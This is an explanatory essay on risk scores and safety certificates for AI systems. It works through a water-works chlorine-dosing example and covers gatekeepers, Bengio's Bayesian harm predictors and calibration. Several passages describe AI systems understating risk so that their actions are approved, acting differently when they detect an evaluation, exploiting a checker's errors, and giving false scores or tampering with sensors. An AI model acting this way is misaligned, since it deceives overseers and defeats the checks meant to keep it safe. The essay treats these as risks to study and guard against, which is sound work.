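# Risk scores and safety guarantees for AI systems' effects on the world: what would make a certificate credible

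## What are a risk score and a safety certificate?

A risk score for an AI system is the estimated probability that one of the system's actions, or its deployment as a whole, will cause a stated harm within a stated time. A safety certificate is a claim about such a risk, together with its assumptions, the evidence for it and a way for outsiders to check it. Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must meet strict certification rules, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently risky or capable AI systems should too. The paper introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for proposals that combine a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a procedure that shows how far the system meets that statement according to the model.

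Bridges offer a precedent for such guarantees. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Developers of large AI models have mostly relied on testing and on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can find faults, but they do not by themselves give a comparable figure for the faults they miss.

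### The water works

A water works is a convenient and realistic example. Dalrymple and colleagues name water supply among the infrastructure their methods might protect. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists water and wastewater operations among possible applications.

Suppose an AI system reads the plant's sensors and proposes once an hour how much chlorine to add, making 8,760 proposals over a year. The harm is water leaving the plant with more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024) reproduces the US drinking-water rule that sets this maximum residual for chlorine. In this example, one hour above that level counts as the harm, whether or not it would breach the law.

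Too little chlorine is also dangerous, because chlorine controls microbes. Pennsylvania DEP's *SDRR by state* lists one American state's rule requiring at least 0.2 mg of free chlorine per litre in the distribution system. An AI system that always proposed a dose of zero would do very well on the stated harm but could make people in the town ill.

### What a risk figure has to name

The phrase "a one-in-a-million risk" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model crosses it. For that, they need to know the harm, its severity, the conditions of use, and the horizon, which is the period or number of actions the figure covers.

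Defining the harm includes choosing a baseline to compare it with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which deals with people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, separates the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds. An example specification in Ammann's plan likewise sets an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. At the water works, doing nothing would mean sending out undisinfected water, so the sensible baseline is the operator or the older controller that the AI system replaces.

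Severity matters, but the example counts every level above 4 mg as the same harm. An hour at 4.1 mg is a small matter, since EPA's *Drinking Water Regulations*, a table from the US environmental regulator, lists eye and nose irritation and stomach discomfort as possible effects of long-term exposure above the limit. A night at 40 mg may be more serious. One remedy is to multiply the severity of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends this sum, the expected harm, as the basic quantity for misuse thresholds. But expected harm doesn't distinguish one death every year from a thousand deaths once in a thousand years.

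Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the importance of conditions of use with a self-driving car that has a good test record. If human drivers grow used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the record may no longer predict how safe the car is. Conditions can also change at the water works. The state rules quoted above let operators, with official approval, temporarily raise chlorine levels after a broken main or storm run-off, and a risk figure for ordinary running does not cover those periods.

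The same figure can mean very different levels of risk depending on its horizon. *Affirmative safety* (2024) offers, purely as illustrations, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled cyberattack capabilities leading to a major national security risk, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 sounds strict if it applies per year, but if it applies per query, it would allow about ten such events a day on a system that answers a million queries daily.

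The conversion is simple. If each action carries a probability p of harm, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one harm in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is very close to n × p when that product is small. Say that each chlorine dose carries a risk of 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. Over 8,760 doses this becomes 8.76 × 10⁻⁵, about 9 in 100,000 a year. The product n × p is also a ceiling, with or without independence, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities. A thousand plants running the same software, and probably sharing its faults, would face a combined risk of at most about 9 in 100 a year. Working backwards, an operator who wants no more than 1 in 100,000 a year at one plant can allow each dose only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

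The shortcut overstates the answer when the risks are larger. At 10⁻⁴ per dose, n × p gives 88%, while the exact formula for independent doses gives 58%.

### The societal risk curve

Safety engineers keep severity and frequency separate by drawing a societal risk curve, also called an F/N curve. For each size of harm X, the curve plots the number of events per year with consequences greater than X, according to Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels*. Harm is usually measured in deaths, but any measure of severity will work. A limit on risk can be drawn as a line on the same chart, and a system meets the limit if its curve stays below the line everywhere.

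To use invented numbers, a regulator might allow the water works to exceed 4 mg per litre once in 10,000 years, 10 mg once in 100,000 years, and 40 mg once in a million years. An AI system with a yearly risk of 9 in 100,000 of exceeding 4 mg would just meet the first limit, which is 10 in 100,000. We can't tell from that figure whether it would meet the other two.

Regulators often draw two lines. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* describes a scheme in which risks above the upper line are intolerable, risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and the operator must reduce risks between the lines as far as is reasonably practicable. According to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from HSE, the British safety regulator, intolerable risks require action almost regardless of cost. A steep line gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

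Where to set risk thresholds is a question of values, and regulators set them differently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds that societal risk thresholds vary more strongly than other kinds. It describes how maritime regulators adopted a ratio of social benefit to deaths from aviation, with company revenue as a proxy for benefit. It calls this method questionable for AI because revenue may miss benefits such as basic scientific advances. Dalrymple and colleagues would like the criteria to come from collective deliberation.

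### Estimates, bounds and proofs

Two risk figures can be for the same harm and time horizon but be justified in different ways. An estimate is a best guess. For example, a model trained on the plant's records might put the risk of tonight's 2 a.m. dose at 3 in a billion. The true probability could be a tenth of that or a hundred times more. We could learn how far to trust such scores only by testing their calibration, which means comparing many of them with later events.

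A bound is a value that the true probability does not exceed, under stated assumptions. Repeated observation can provide one. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that the car stays in the same operating domain. The conclusion is only probable because a system with a higher failure rate can pass the same test by luck, so a statistical bound comes with a second number, the confidence level.

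A proof derives the claim from premises by logic, without sampling. Suppose the dosing pump can deliver at most 600 grams of chlorine an hour, at least 200 cubic metres of water pass through the plant every hour, and the incoming water carries at most 0.5 mg of chlorine per litre. One gram per cubic metre equals one milligram per litre, so the pump adds at most 600 ÷ 200 = 3 mg per litre. If the chlorine mixes evenly, the water leaves with at most 3.5 mg per litre. Under these premises, no dose the AI system could propose would break the 4 mg limit.

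A proof can also put an upper limit on a probability. If we weaken the premise about flow and assume only that the flow drops below 200 cubic metres with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸ in any hour, the same argument proves that the risk in any hour is at most 10⁻⁸. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a limit sound, meaning that the true probability is at most the stated value, and they treat a proof of zero risk as a special case. With either premise, the guarantee holds relative to the model of the plant.

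The literature on guaranteed safe AI uses the word "guarantee" more loosely than this might suggest. Its founding definition also allows an estimate of an upper bound that approaches a correct value as computing time grows. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first plan for the ARIA programme, allowed such methods if they include an adversarial search for bad cases. But without a stated margin of error for the computing time actually used, the result can still be too low, so it is safer to treat it as an estimate rather than a guarantee.

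### Outputs and outcomes

"The system never prints a password" is a property of outputs. Given a list of passwords, a simple program can check every text against the list and block any match, without information about what happens afterwards. Inspecting the output alone cannot establish that nobody is hurt, because that is a property of outcomes. At the water works, 600 grams of chlorine in 200 cubic metres of water adds 3 mg per litre and does no harm. If a valve fault has reduced the volume to 120 cubic metres, the same output adds a harmful 5 mg per litre.

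Predicting how the dose will affect the water requires a world model, a mathematical description of what happens when the system acts. Here it would cover the flow, the mixing, the chlorine already present and the behaviour of the pump. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only establish relations between inputs and outputs. Dalrymple acknowledges in the plan for ARIA that some of these relations are worth establishing, such as adversarial robustness (roughly, that small malicious changes to an input do not disrupt the output), but argues that they cannot amount to physical safety.

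A plant that caps the dose and checks only the cap still depends on the world model. The engineer used the model before the system was switched on, because choosing 600 grams as a safe cap required the figure for the flow.

A world model needs only as much detail as the harm and the setting require, so a model of chlorine dosing can leave out the town's traffic. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is a much harder case, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it.

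### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a component that blocks a proposed action unless the action's estimated or proved risk is below a set limit. In Dalrymple's plan, the gatekeeper's main task is to prove that the AI system meets its specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences.

At the water works, the gatekeeper would run every hour. The AI system proposes a dose, the gatekeeper calculates the risk of exceeding 4 mg per litre given the current flow and sensor readings, and the dose goes to the pump only if that risk is at most 10⁻⁸. If the gatekeeper blocks a dose, the water still has to be disinfected. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's controller likewise can't be safely switched off in traffic, and they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. At the water works, the backup could be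 a simple controller with a long track record.

The yearly figure of 9 in 100,000 then follows from the hourly limit, provided that the backup also meets the limit and the gatekeeper's numbers are upper bounds. If those numbers are estimates that sometimes run low, their sum is also an estimate rather than a bound.

ARIA has since lowered its expectations that the gatekeeper will become an international norm. Ammann writes that timely consensus on such a workflow has become less likely. The programme now focuses on tools for formal modelling and verification, and on making society more resilient.

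### What a certificate contains

Dalrymple takes the word "certificate" from computer science, where a certifying algorithm returns its answer with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it. For example, a program that reports that a large number is not prime can also return two smaller factors, which anyone can multiply to check the answer, even though finding them may be hard. Because checking a result can be much easier than finding it, the ARIA plan allows a powerful, untrusted AI system to search for safety proofs, as long as a small, trusted program checks them. The proofs would support claims of the form "if condition A holds at one time, the probability of B at a later time lies within a stated range."

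Ammann uses "certificate" for the evidence alone, but a plant manager or a regulator also needs the rest of the package. For the water works, the package might look like this:

| Part | Content for the water works |
|---|---|
| Claim | In any hour, the probability that water leaves the plant above 4 mg of chlorine per litre is at most 10⁻⁸; over a year, at most 9 in 100,000 |
| Assumptions | The pump delivers at most 600 g an hour; the flow drops below 200 m³ with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸ in any hour; incoming water carries at most 0.5 mg per litre; the chlorine mixes evenly |
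| Evidence | The derivation of the claim from the assumptions; test results for the pump; records of flow and incoming chlorine |
| Means of checking | A short program that repeats the derivation; access to the records for an outside engineer; the serial number of the installed pump |
| Expiry | Twelve months after issue, or at once if the plant replaces the pump or the flow drops below 200 m³ an hour |

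The serial number addresses a problem that Ammann raises. People who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them. A correct proof about a 600-gram pump doesn't help a plant that has installed a 900-gram one. A regulator may issue a licence based on a certificate, but the licence is a separate legal act.

An expiry date makes the proof safer to rely on and also easier to produce, because a shorter period leaves less to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless a fresh verification succeeds. Some assumptions can fail long before the expiry date, so the plant also needs a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether those assumptions still hold. The monitor would read the flow meter and switch control to the backup if the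 flow fell below 200 cubic metres an hour.

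## How could an AI system estimate the harm its actions will do?

The gatekeeper at the water works needs a probability of harm for a dose that nobody has given yet. An engineer could estimate it by asking the AI system that proposed the dose, asking a second AI system that judges the first one's proposals, or running many simulations of the plant. Much of the theory behind the second option comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that he had launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design.

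### Asking the system that acts

The simplest method is to ask the AI system, in its instructions, how probable it is that a dose will take the water above 4 mg per litre. A language model will answer with a number. The plant needs no second model or simulator, and the acting system already has the plan and context that an outside judge would have to reconstruct.

A language model's estimate of risk is hard to interpret. The model first learns by predicting human text, so its answer is partly a guess at what a person would write. Developers then train it on people's reactions to its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this second stage explicitly rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. A low risk figure lets the proposed action go ahead, so a system trained to complete tasks might learn to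 give low figures without anyone intending it. The paper also cites evidence that models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, which would make good test results less reassuring.

An honest model can still be overconfident. Several explanations often fit the training data equally well. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that ordinary training does not penalise a model for assigning all the probability to one of them. If the action is harmless under that explanation, the model will report a tiny risk. Averaging a hundred answers to the same question won't remove the error.

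Some evidence suggests that language models can report on their own workings. On its research page, LawZero describes an experiment in which researchers disturbed a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, at one sentence of a text. They either blanked out some activations or added random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters located the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy. But the experiment didn't test whether models can forecast the effects of actions, such as what a dose will do to a town's water, so it gives little support to a self-reported risk of 10⁻⁸.

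### Asking a separate predictor

A predictor separate from the acting system needs a description of the action and the situation, a definition of harm, and data on what such actions lead to. It has no task of its own to complete, which removes one cause of underestimated harm. But it still makes errors, and the acting system can end up choosing actions whose harm the predictor underestimates.

Suppose the acting system compares 1,000 possible doses, each with a true risk of 10⁻⁶, and the predictor randomly scores each one either ten times too high or ten times too low. If the system picks the dose with the lowest score, that score will almost certainly be 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true risk, even if the system is not trying to deceive the predictor. A system that learns from experience which proposals are approved could find such underestimates much more efficiently.

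In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore require the checking AI system to be at least as capable as the one it checks. This rules out using a small, cheap system to guard a powerful one. Two systems built from the same underlying model might meet the requirement and still have the same blind spots.

### Running a simulation many times

A simulator of the water works could draw a flow, an incoming chlorine level and a pump error at random, calculate the chlorine in the outgoing water, and record whether it exceeds 4 mg per litre. The share of runs that exceed this limit is the estimated risk of harm. Such a simulator is a probabilistic program, meaning a program that makes random choices with stated probabilities. It needs equations for the plant and probabilities for the inputs, and an engineer can inspect both.

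Estimating the risk of a rare harm by simulation takes many runs. If the risk is 10⁻⁸ per run, harm occurs about once in every 100 million runs. An estimate that is typically within 10% of the simulator's true probability of harm needs about 100 harmful runs, or about 10 billion runs in total.

Breaking the problem into parts can reduce the number of simulations needed. Suppose harm can happen only after a valve fault, and a fault occurs with a probability of 10⁻⁶ in any hour. The engineer can then simulate only hours with a fault. If 100 out of 10,000 such runs end above 4 mg, the risk is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. This takes 10,000 runs instead of 10 billion, but the answer now depends on a fault rate taken from maintenance records and on the claim that nothing else can cause the harm, and more runs would not correct a mistake in either.

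Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects that simulators usually cover only the physical world, while many unforeseen effects of AI systems will fall on people and their relationships. This objection applies strongly to chatbots but only weakly to physical hazards such as chlorine. Worden also wants world models to consist of symbolic AI or conventional software, because nobody can form a workable theory of a large neural network. He compares one to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that it works for those 120 cases.

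Worden's standard is reasonable for a waterworks, where engineers know most of the equations, but nobody has comparable equations for how people respond to advice. Bengio instead proposes learning the world model from data and trying to track how uncertain that model is.

### Averaging over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that different theories of the world can fit the same data and disagree about whether an action is dangerous. A theory is a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise. Each theory begins with a prior weight, P(theory). Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability of the data under the theory, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all theories. The result is each theory's posterior weight, P(theory | data).

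The prior can favour simple theories. In the 2025 paper, every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

The risk score is then the average over all theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, the water works is restarting after a repair, and the operator accepts a looser limit of 1 in 1,000 for the first dose. Three theories about the flow meter fit the readings so far.

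| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meter is accurate | 0.90 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000009 |
| The meter reads somewhat high | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.000009 |
| The meter has frozen at an old reading | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The average is about 0.002, or 1 in 500, and the gatekeeper blocks the dose. The least likely theory accounts for 99.5% of that average. A predictor that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 1 in a million, and the gatekeeper would allow the dose.

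The same method can handle unclear instructions. If an order to keep the water safe has several plausible readings, the predictor can average over them instead of choosing one. The 2025 paper gives this as a main advantage of the Bayesian approach, because an action that is dangerous under only one plausible reading can still score above the limit.

The weakness is that the score depends almost entirely on the weight given to an unlikely theory, and that weight is hard to get right. If the theory that the meter is frozen had a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the average would drop to about 0.0002 and the dose would pass.

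### Taking the worst plausible theory

The true risk can exceed the average. If the meter has frozen, the risk is 0.2, a hundred times the average. The 2024 paper therefore proposes a more cautious score, the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, Bengio and colleagues rank them by posterior weight and choose a cut-off α between 0 and 1. They keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The accurate meter always stays. The meter that reads high stays if 0.09 ≥ α × 0.99, that is, if α is at most about 0.091. The frozen meter stays if 0.01 ≥ α × 1, that is, if α is at most 0.01.

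The cautious score therefore depends on the cut-off, α. It is 0.2 if α is 0.01 or less, 10⁻⁴ if α is between 0.01 and 0.091, and 10⁻⁶ above that. With α at 0.05, the cautious score is twenty times lower than the average, so the gatekeeper passes a dose that it would have blocked using the average.

The paper's main theorem shows how small α has to be. Let δ be the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If

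α < δ × P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is the true theory's prior weight, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the cautious score, at any time or for any action.

The proof tracks the weight of the true theory as data come in. Each observation multiplies this weight by the observation's probability under the true theory, divided by its average probability under all the theories. It therefore multiplies the inverse of the weight by the reciprocal of that ratio. When we average this reciprocal over the observations the true theory would produce, the true theory's probabilities cancel, and the remaining terms add up to at most 1. So the inverse weight does not grow on average.

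By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, a positive quantity of this kind has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If α is smaller than δ times that prior weight, then with at least the same probability the true theory always stays on the list, and the worst theory on the list is at least as bad as the truth.

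If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 and the operator wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.005. The frozen meter then stays on the list, and the bound is 0.2. Since no prior weight can exceed 1, α must always be smaller than δ. The lower score of 10⁻⁴ requires α to be above 0.01, so the theorem can never support that score with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01).

The hourly limit of 10⁻⁸ from the earlier example would be far harder to support. A guarantee with a 5% chance of failing can't back a claim about one chance in a hundred million, so δ would also have to be around 10⁻⁸. If the true theory began as one of a thousand equally likely candidates, α would have to be below 10⁻¹¹, which is so low that almost any theory that isn't absurd could block a dose.

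The paper also has a simpler rule for independent observations from one unchanging source. It multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and selects the theory with the largest product. In the example, this is the frozen meter, with a bound of 0.2. Once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can have a larger product only if its probability of harm is higher, so the selected theory is at least as dangerous as the true one. The theorem shows that this happens after enough data but doesn't specify how much. A plant whose controller changes its doses in response to earlier readings would not meet the independence condition.

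### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior weight above zero. If a contractor has connected the dosing pump to the wrong tank and no theory on the list includes that possibility, a smaller α will not help.

More data may not help either. The paper's appendix gives an example equivalent to tossing a fair coin when the only theories considered are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same margin. As the tosses continue, the predictor puts almost all its weight on one false theory, then on the other, and keeps switching forever. In less awkward cases with independent data, the weight settles on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory that predicts ordinary flow readings closely can still be badly wrong about a rare overdose.

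A subtler problem is how the plant records harm. The harm signal might appear when the water exceeds 4 mg, or it might appear when the outlet sensor reads above 4 mg. These two theories make the same predictions while the sensor works, so no amount of data from that period will separate them. If the sensor fails, the data will favour the second theory, under which an overdose that the sensor misses isn't a harm. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α is very likely to keep both theories on the list until the first failure. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the gatekeeper has a chance to block the first attempt.

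The theorems also assume exact posterior weights. A computer can only approximate these weights for any realistic set of theories, and the paper lists the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

### The exploding bandit

The 2024 paper tests these scores in a small simulated game based on a bandit, a gambling machine with several arms. This one has ten arms, each with ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features count towards the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. Each reward also includes random noise. The machine explodes and ends the game if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 moves.

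There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, and each counts as a theory. Before every move, a guardrail (the paper's word for a gatekeeper) forbids any arm whose risk score is above a limit. The researchers compared guardrails that used the average or one of the two cautious scores with a guardrail that was given the hidden list, across 10,000 games for each setting.

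With the average, the agent never died when the limit was low but often died when it was higher. The main cautious score rejected few actions when α was near 1, and the agent often died. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler cautious rule, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as restrictive as the main score with a low α.

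Even the cheating guardrail, whose risk scores were correct, allowed many deaths when the limit was 0.1 per move, because that limit did not account for the number of moves. Over 25 moves at that risk, the probability of death is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The researchers also found that the cautious score was usually at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened more often than the theorem guarantees. But that guarantee is easy to exceed, because with 1,024 equally likely theories the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually gave a score that was too low, so the scores that were high enough came mostly from safer actions.

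This was a favourable test, since there were only 1,024 theories and the true one was always among them. Even so, the cautious score had no clear advantage over the plain average. In practice, the theorem seems useful mainly for showing how small α must be, and the experiment shows how much useful activity such a small α would prevent.

### Scientist AI

The 2025 paper proposes a larger system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that explain the data. The other, a neural network called the inference machine, learns to quickly average the theories' predictions. It can train partly on data simulated from the theories, so the design combines a separate predictor with simulation. Scientist AI could serve as a gatekeeper for other AI systems and for its own answers.

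Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, because the training objective has a single best solution. They acknowledge that researchers have so far used these methods only on field-specific theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate.

The approximation is difficult because it can miss unlikely theories. If a predictor sampled 100 theories according to their weights in the water works example, it would miss the frozen-meter theory 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). When it did, its score would be about 10⁻⁵ instead of 0.002. A generator designed to search for dangerous theories could do better, but the 2024 paper lists doing this efficiently as an open problem.

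### Can the predictor itself be trusted?

A predictor with goals of its own could give false risk scores to bring about outcomes it preferred. The 2026 paper tries to show that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor. Its design labels most human text as a record that someone made a claim, and represents the truth of the claim separately. The predictor can then learn that people say a chemical is harmless without concluding that it is. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

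The paper's guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with giving no answer. Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. A limit of 0.69 lets the odds almost double. The probability could then rise from 1 in a million to nearly 2 in a million, or from 10% to about 18%, so the rule doesn't cap the total risk. The rule also depends on withholding being the safe choice, which it isn't at a water works without a backup controller. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

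The central theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by more than a set threshold. The paper groups the predictors that could exist before training by how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 10⁻⁹. According to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet yield a figure for a certificate.

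The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single flaw could cause all the errors, for example if the predictor failed to recognise slow emotional manipulation as harmful.

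The theorem also measures danger against the ideal Bayesian answers, which can themselves be wrong. If the training data contained too little about frozen meters, even an honest predictor could give the restart dose a low score. Many releases that each pass the guardrail could also add up to a large risk, so a real deployment would need a further argument that limiting the risk of each answer limits the total. Experiments could provide evidence against the theory, for example by finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, but the paper acknowledges that failing to find them would not certify a small R.

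LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The design is also incomplete, because the paper sets out requirements for labelling text as claims or facts but doesn't give a finished algorithm for doing so.

LawZero's immediate goal is more modest than a complete Scientist AI. It wants to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). A trained predictor would let researchers compare harm scores with what happens in the real world,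 which neither the theorems nor the bandit game allows.

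## How can a risk score be checked?

One outcome is very little evidence of whether a risk score is right. If the predictor at the water works estimates the risk of tonight's 2 a.m. dose at 1 in 10,000 and the water stays below 4 mg of chlorine per litre, the score may be right, but the water would usually have stayed below that level even if the risk were 1 in 100. Any check therefore needs to compare many scores with their outcomes.

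### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if harm follows about 1% of the actions it scores at 1%, about 10% of those it scores at 10%, and so on. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) turns this into a test. The tester groups the predictions by value, measures how far each value is from the share of times the event happened in that group, and averages these distances, weighted by group size. The predictor passes if the average is within a set margin.

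In their example, the weather has an 80% chance of staying the same from one day to the next. A forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one passes the test over ten days, while one who announces 100% and 0% fails. But a forecaster who blurs the 80% and 20% forecasts into 60% and 40% also passes, because it rained on three of the five days with a 60% forecast. A predictor that gave every chlorine dose the plant's average risk would likewise be calibrated but useless to a gatekeeper, which has to tell a dangerous dose from an ordinary one.

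### Scoring rules

A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. If p is the stated probability of harm, the logarithmic score is

−ln p if harm happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

Lower is better. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 costs 9.21 if harm follows and 0.0001 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore does best by stating its real belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Simply counting correct decisions is not strictly proper, because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of a threshold. A gatekeeper with a limit of 10⁻⁸ would get the same mark for a score of 10⁻⁹ as for one of 10⁻¹⁵.

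The logarithmic score also gives the blurred weather forecasts a worse average than the honest ones, 0.67 compared with 0.50 in the long run. *Calibeating* (2022) splits this score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which depends on how well the forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones.

The main alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is also strictly proper, but it barely penalizes errors about rare events. According to *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009), stating a probability q when the true probability is p adds an average penalty of (q − p)². Stating 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 therefore adds the same penalty as stating 50.09% when the truth is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error almost 900 times as much as the second. It also becomes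 infinite if harm follows a forecast of exactly zero, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes. A predictor that has called one harmful action impossible can therefore never recover its average score, which seems about right for risk scores.

### Rare harms

Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions, each with a risk score of 1 in 10,000. We should expect one harm if the score is right and ten if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The expected logarithmic scores of a predictor that states the false figure and one that states the true figure differ by

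0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

nats per forecast. A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits.

Over 10,000 actions, the difference adds up to 14 nats, and ten harms would be convincing evidence against the lower figure. But almost all of this evidence comes from the harms. After 1,000 actions, there is a 37% chance that no harm has happened, in which case the predictor that understates the risk tenfold has the better score.

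The hourly limit of 10⁻⁸ at the water works is far too low for this kind of check. One plant produces 8,760 scores a year, so if the scores are right, the expected rate is one harm in about 11,400 years. With pooled records from a thousand plants, the expected wait for one harm would be about 11 years if the scores were right, and about a year if they were ten times too low. The rarity of harm also limits what testing can establish about a whole system's failure rate.

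The plant could instead check the predictor on a more common event, such as water above 3 mg per litre. If it forecasts that event badly, the plant would have good reason to distrust its forecasts of overdoses. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence that the overdose forecasts are reliable, because a frozen flow meter might cause most of the overdoses and hardly any of the smaller excesses.

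### How well do language models predict their own results?

Researchers who study calibration in AI agents have mostly looked at task failure, which is much more common than harm. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before they tried. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In a second experiment, they offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, with tasks that the model could solve half the time. Some models learned from their failures to turn down more contracts, but all of them continued to predict success more than half the time. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates.

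More information about the task did not reliably help. In the third experiment, which used 500 longer programming tasks, the models gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and then asked a second agent, built on the same model, to review each solution. Reviewers using GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the average gap between stated and observed rates from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

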